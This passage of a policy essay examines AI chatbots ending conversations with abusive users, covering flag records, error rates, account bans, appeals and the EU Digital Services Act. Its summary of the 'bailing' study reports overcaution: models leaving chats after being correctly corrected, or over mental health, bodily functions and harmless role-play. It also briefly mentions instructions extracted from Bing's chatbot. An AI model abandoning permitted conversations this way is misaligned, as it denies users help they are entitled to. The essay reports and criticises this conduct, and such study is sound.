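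The most obvious objection is privacy. People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and affairs, and they may say less if they know one conversation can affect the next. *What's in a Name?*, a paper on the sociology of anonymity, lists the free flow of communication, protection and experimentation among the reasons for anonymity, and accountability and reciprocity among the reasons for identifying people. Friedman and Resnick note that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some guarantee of anonymity.

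A company could store only the number of flags and their dates, without the conversations. This would reveal much less, but it would make the record almost impossible to dispute. The novelist could not show that her two flags came from a scene in a book if nobody had kept the scene. And if a family shares an account, a father's insults would count against his children.

Mistakes also add up in a long record. If an assistant wrongly flags a civil user in 1 per cent of chats, and the errors are independent, about 26 per cent of civil users will have at least two flags after 100 chats. A rule that treated two flags as near-proof of abuse would then punish about a quarter of a company's regular customers. If the count covers only the last ten chats, the chance that a civil user has at least two flags at any given moment is about 0.4 per cent. So flags need to expire to limit wrongful punishment,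 even if forgiveness is not a goal.

Harré suggests letting the offence counter shrink with time, so that a user who stays away long enough returns with a clean record. Johnson's rules instead count each agent's good and bad outcomes, and shrink both counts at the same rate while the agent is inactive. An absence therefore leaves the agent's score unchanged but lets later good outcomes raise it faster. For example, an agent with one good outcome and nine bad ones has a score of 0.1, and one more good outcome raises it only to 0.18. If a long absence first shrinks the counts to 0.1 and 0.9, one good outcome raises the score to 0.55. Johnson's simulation never used the protocol's graduated sanctions, so nobody knows how well they would work in practice.

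The case for a long memory of insults is weak because the harm is uncertain, no other users are waiting for reassurance, and somebody who was vicious during a terrible week should be able to come back without the assistant bringing it up. A company could start smaller by keeping the count when a user edits an earlier message. The edited branch belongs to the same conversation, so this would reveal nothing new about the user, and the woman with the spreadsheets would still keep her files.

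The case for remembering across chats is stronger for harmful requests. After an assistant refuses to help with an acid attack, the user can open a new chat and ask for the same information in innocent-looking pieces. Remembering the refusal would protect a possible victim even if it didn't deter the user. But a mistake would also do more harm, because the assistant could treat a crime writer flagged by mistake with suspicion for weeks, and the writer wouldn't know why.

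## Who checks the assistant's judgement of the user?

If an assistant flags a crime writer by mistake, the writer needs someone to complain to. Users of Ostrom's commons usually had someone, because monitors answered to them (principle 4) and they had a quick, cheap way to settle disputes (principle 6).

In a chat, the assistant receives the insult, is the only witness to it, decides whether it was abuse, and imposes the penalty. It answers to the company that made it, whereas Spanish farmers could get a bad guard dismissed or take their complaint to Valencia's water court. A user who finds an assistant unfair can cancel the subscription, but the assistant will continue to judge other users.

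Giving one party all these roles would matter less if assistants were rarely wrong.

### When models leave for no good reason

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, studied when language models choose to leave a conversation, which they call "bailing". They had three fairly small models answer each user message in turn from real conversations between people and older chatbots. Depending on the version of the experiment, a model could leave by calling a software tool, writing a particular phrase, or saying so when an inserted message asked whether it wanted to continue.

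The models left 0.28 to 32 per cent of the conversations. Ensign and colleagues estimate the real range is about 0.06 to 7 per cent, partly because models seem more likely to leave when a different model wrote the earlier replies.

The model Qwen2.5-7B responded to the inserted question by choosing to leave in 8,319 cases, but 1,852 of these exits (22 per cent) were mistakes in which it had misunderstood what it was reading. For example, if the user had been asking for translations, it treated the question as one more text to translate. Ensign and colleagues then asked the model to confirm that it wanted to leave. This caught only 3 of the 1,852 mistakes, or 166 when the model could reason before answering. A larger model would probably do better, but the result is a bad sign for any scheme that relies on an assistant to reconsider its own decision.

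In other cases the model interpreted the conversation correctly but still left for a poor reason. Qwen sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, because it had lost confidence in its ability to give accurate information. It also left people who wrote in capitals, mentioned mental health problems or discussed writer's block, stating that it found such emotional topics difficult. Some exits followed questions about normal bodily functions, and Ensign and colleagues worry that leaving at that point could make people ashamed of those functions. Models sometimes left harmless role-play, perhaps because people often use role-play to get round safety rules.

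The same model also left different conversations depending on whether it could leave by using a tool, writing a phrase or answering a question. If its decisions reflected a consistent standard for which users had gone too far, the method should have mattered less.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot had similar trouble in 2023, when users complained that it ended conversations too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial answers. They quote instructions that a user claimed to have extracted from the chatbot. These told it to stop whenever it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user", which would cover most complaints about a wrong answer.

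None of this measures how well models recognise abuse. Ensign and colleagues also wrote 1,630 tests to compare a wider range of models, but each test was a single message, so they left out abusive users and anything else that takes several turns to develop.

Guey and colleagues, who tested eight newer models, offer some reassurance about frustrated users. On two tasks, they compared a scripted user who became abusive with one who stayed frustrated but never insulted the assistant. The models announced an unconditional end to 11 of the 96 abusive conversations and 1 of the 64 frustrated ones. Across all the abusive conversations, the models announced an end about as often in English (30 of 192) as in Chinese (32 of 192).

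The models responded very differently to the same abusive user. Four of the eight never announced an unconditional end to the conversation, while the other four did so in 10 to 24 of their 48 conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so 15 times and its GPT-5.5 never did, so a user who has learned what one version tolerates may be wrong about the next.

To find out how often models withdraw from the wrong person, researchers would have to test them on a mixture of abusers, novelists and people in distress. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Anthropic's published enforcement figures include the number of banned accounts but not the number of chats Claude has closed.

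### Abuse detectors and fiction

Companies also use separate software to check people's conversations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes "classifiers", versions of Claude that look for particular kinds of violation while the main conversation continues.

Zeng and colleagues found that simpler detectors can do this job badly. Only 11.5 per cent of the messages their word list flagged for swearing contained swearing at the assistant. The false alarms included fiction, role-play, quotations and requests for translation. Their other detector, OpenAI's moderation tool, measures how toxic a text is but not whom it is aimed at. They checked 223 messages that this tool had flagged for harassment or hatred and the word list had not, and found that only 18 were aimed at the assistant. In most of the others, the user asked it to produce something toxic, such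 as a racist joke, which may well break a company's rules but isn't abuse of the assistant.

Requiring the two detectors to agree helped, but not enough. About 35 per cent of the messages that both flagged were hostile to the assistant, and most of the rest were erotica and role-play full of swearing. Among 29 messages that neither had flagged, Zeng and colleagues found 4 that the detectors should have caught.

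These conversations date from 2023, and a modern classifier that reads the whole chat must do better than a word list, but it is hard to know how much better. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 says that a new moderation model scored 42 per cent higher than the old one, and that much of the work went into languages other than English. Because the starting point is unknown, we can't use that figure to estimate how often the new model will mistake a novelist's villain for the novelist herself.

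### What a user can do about a mistake

Suppose an assistant reads the brutal father's lines in the novelist's scene as abuse. The novelist can explain the scene while the chat is open. According to Ensign and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 instructions required Claude to give an explicit warning before closing a chat, so she should get at least one chance to explain. This gives her a kind of hearing within seconds, but the assistant whose reading she disputes also decides whether to accept her explanation.

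After the assistant ends a chat, the user can edit an earlier message and continue from there, or start a new chat. Anthropic invites users to report a surprising exit with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a feedback button, but doesn't promise a reply.

Editing a message is quicker and cheaper than going to Valencia's Thursday court, and it gets the novelist back to work without anybody deciding who was right. A farmer needed a ruling because somebody else had the water, but the novelist isn't competing with anyone for her chat. Because starting a new chat is easy, closing one is a weak deterrent, but a mistaken closure is also fairly easy to bear.

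Editing doesn't correct the assistant, though, so it may misread the next chapter the same way. Editing also doesn't help if the assistant has only become curt, because she then has no decision to contest.

Ensign and colleagues suggest two ways to make mistakes less harmful. A model could stop replying without closing the chat and resume if the user calmed down or changed the subject, or it could impose a timeout. Auren, a subscription app built on Claude, lets the model block a user for a period it chooses, with longer blocks for repeated or very serious abuse and permanent ones in the worst cases. This is closer to Ostrom's graduated sanctions than anything in Claude's own apps, but a mistaken permanent block is also much harder to correct by editing a message.

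### Warnings, bans and appeals

A user who loses an account can't get it back by editing a message. Companies can take away an account when its user breaks their rules on harmful use, and they have built something like a scale of sanctions that includes this penalty.

OpenAI's 2024 report describes a system that records each account's violations and automatically warns users that they may lose their accounts. If someone repeatedly misuses one service, OpenAI may block them from that service or terminate their account. It can terminate an account immediately for the worst violations, such as uploading images of child sexual abuse. Human reviewers typically decide whether each violation that could lead to termination occurred, and a person also reviews appeals.

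This has the memory that a single chat lacks, but users have a weaker position in it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that OpenAI "may" tell users what it has done and why, and "may" reassess the decision if they object. It sets no deadline, and it warns that misusing the complaints process can also lead to action. That rule is a sensible guard against nuisance complaints, though it could also deter users with real ones.

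Anthropic sends warnings too, and users who disagree with one can email the company. Banned users can log in to fill out an appeal form. *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that responses are taking longer than normal but doesn't give the normal response time. In the meantime, people banned from personal accounts for breaking the usage policy can usually export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they get depending on the violation.

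Anthropic publishes how many people appeal and how many succeed. The table compares the figures in its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last two rows are calculated from those figures.

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,500 | 42,000 |
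| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Bans overturned per 100 appeals | 4.2 | 10.6 |

Most of the growth came after the second half of 2025, when Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts. The number rose nearly eightfold over the next six months. The share of appeals that succeeded was about two and a half times as high in 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic may have become more generous with appeals, or it may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts.

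At least 42,000 bans were mistakes, assuming Anthropic was right to overturn them. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The real number is probably well below that, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, and many of the banned accounts may belong to spammers or to people in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. The figures don't separate these groups or show how many bans were related to abuse.

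Users who submit a form may not get a reply. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's system for European users. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. These reports were about content, so appeals against penalties may fare better.

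### A school between the pupil and the company

An account system adds a layer above the chat, but it differs from the nested layers in Ostrom's eighth principle. Valencia's court applied the rules of whichever canal was in dispute, whereas a chat has no rules of its own for the account system to apply. The company runs both layers, and because Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, the upper layer may repeat the lower one's mistakes.

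Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong's book divides property into five rights: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. An "authorized user" has only the first two, while a "proprietor" has the first four and can therefore regulate how others use the resource and decide who gets in. Studies of fisheries and irrigation systems found that groups could manage a resource well without the right to sell it, but that the rights to manage and exclude made a considerable difference. A chatbot subscriber is at best an authorized user, with no say over who monitors the chats.

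An organisation that builds its own service on a model has more control. For example, a school that runs a tutoring app on Claude through Anthropic's API, which lets outside software use the model, can decide which pupils may use the app and add its own rules about language. It also has a reason to monitor their behaviour, because Anthropic bases its warnings on how much rule-breaking occurs across a customer's whole API account.

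If the app rebukes a pupil for swearing in a play she is writing, her drama teacher can look at the conversation that afternoon, recognise the play and change the app's instructions. This would be a quick, easy and local way to settle a dispute, while the company still enforced its own rules above the teacher's. The pupil and her parents would know whom to complain to.

This is the closest today's arrangements come to principle 8, but it has drawbacks. A school can be as unfair as a company, and a teacher who can read the chats may learn things a pupil meant to keep private. If a few pupils break enough of Anthropic's rules, the whole school may lose the service. Someone who uses a chatbot alone at home has no such body to turn to.

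### Does European law reach a private chat?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to provide some of the missing layers of review. Article 20 lets users complain to a platform for free about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, either for free or for a small fee. That body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform.

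Article 23 is closer to Ostrom's fifth principle. A platform must suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable time. It must also stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit baseless ones, again after a warning and for a reasonable time.

People use the complaints system a great deal. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the figures that the largest services reported for the second half of 2025. The services wholly or partly reversed themselves in 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed the outcome. The rate varied from 9.6 per cent at YouTube to 93.5 per cent at the shopping site SHEIN, so it probably depends heavily on the kind of decision. The services also reported about 1.65 million suspensions for baseless complaints, more than nine-tenths of them imposed by YouTube.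 That was twice as many suspensions as for illegal content.

These three articles apply to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information and disseminate it to the public at a user's request. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) concludes that private messages to ChatGPT don't meet this definition, because the public can't see them. Even a conversation shared by a link doesn't meet it, since nobody can find the conversation without the link. But ChatGPT users can publish "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot with their own instructions, and Lorente and Gardhouse think these do qualify.

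If the novelist published a custom GPT that talked like the brutal father and OpenAI removed it, she could probably complain under Article 20 and then go to an outside body. She probably couldn't do either if an assistant closed a private chat because of the same dialogue.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a class for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot that the Commission has put under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU.

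From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. These duties concern the service as a whole and don't give an individual a new right to challenge the end of a private chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that it is unsettled how far, if at all, the designation covers the chat function. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging.

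The companies are vague about the limits of their duties under the EU Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT itself among the services it covers, and says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, without saying which. OpenAI also counts some warnings as suspensions, so outsiders can't tell from its figures how often a warning is enough. Anthropic says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act. In October 2025, Anthropic was well below the Act's threshold of 45 million users.

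Someone banned from a whole account has a better argument than someone whose chat has closed, because the ban also removes access to any public features the Act does cover. No court or regulator seems to have settled the point. A European user can raise it with OpenAI through the company's official contact point, which is an AI chat interface, or by telephone.

### Could somebody outside the company judge?

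An obvious objection to all these internal appeals is that the company decides whether its own software was at fault, and it pays the person who reviews the ban. Valencia's court, by contrast, excluded the official whose canal was in dispute.

The company also has some bias in the user's favour, since it wasn't the target of the insults and it loses money when it drives away a paying customer. It would probably take more care over a large business account than over somebody using the free version, which is unfair in a different way.

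In the half-year that Maynard studied, outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5 per cent of them, while platforms reversed their own decisions in 39.1 per cent of internal complaints. Comparing these rates doesn't fairly show how favourably each treats users, because people submitted only about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided, and those who persisted that far probably had stronger cases than most.

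Outside bodies also often decide without seeing the evidence. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that Appeals Centre Europe received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about half of them within its scope. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to hand over the content it needed to review them. The centre then issues a default decision, so a user can win without anyone having examined whether the suspension was fair.

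A reviewer of chatbot disputes might have less trouble, because the user often has a copy of the conversation. The novelist could send the whole scene to an outside body herself, and the company would only have to confirm that she hadn't altered it. This would work less well for users whose exports the company had restricted, presumably those accused of the most serious violations.

Ninety days is a tolerable wait for someone who has permanently lost an account, but far too long for a closed chat that the user can resume almost at once. For closed chats, it would make more sense for outside reviewers to read a random sample and decide how many the assistant should have left open. If they read 400 and found 80 mistakes, they could estimate that about 20 per cent of all closures were wrongful, give or take 4 percentage points.

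A sample of closed chats would include users who never complained. It would also expose repeated errors, such as closing chats over violent fiction, that look like isolated accidents to each user. The reviewers would need a matching sample of chats the assistant left open, because otherwise the company could improve its score simply by closing fewer. They would also have to read private conversations. Asking users for permission would protect their privacy but could distort the result, since a novelist would probably agree more readily than someone who had been abusive.

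European law may soon allow some outside checks on these judgements. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study the risks its service creates, and see a case for including the chat function. Outside auditors have already criticised companies on this subject. A review of DSA audits by the accounting firm KPMG found that duties on content moderation received more negative opinions than any others, and that the rules on complaints and suspensions were among the worst rated.

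The choice of reviewers would matter as much as their access. A panel that the company appoints and can dismiss would answer to the company, just as the assistant does. If users' groups or a regulator appointed the panel instead, and it published its reasoning with personal details removed, people could at least see where it drew the line between bad temper and abuse.
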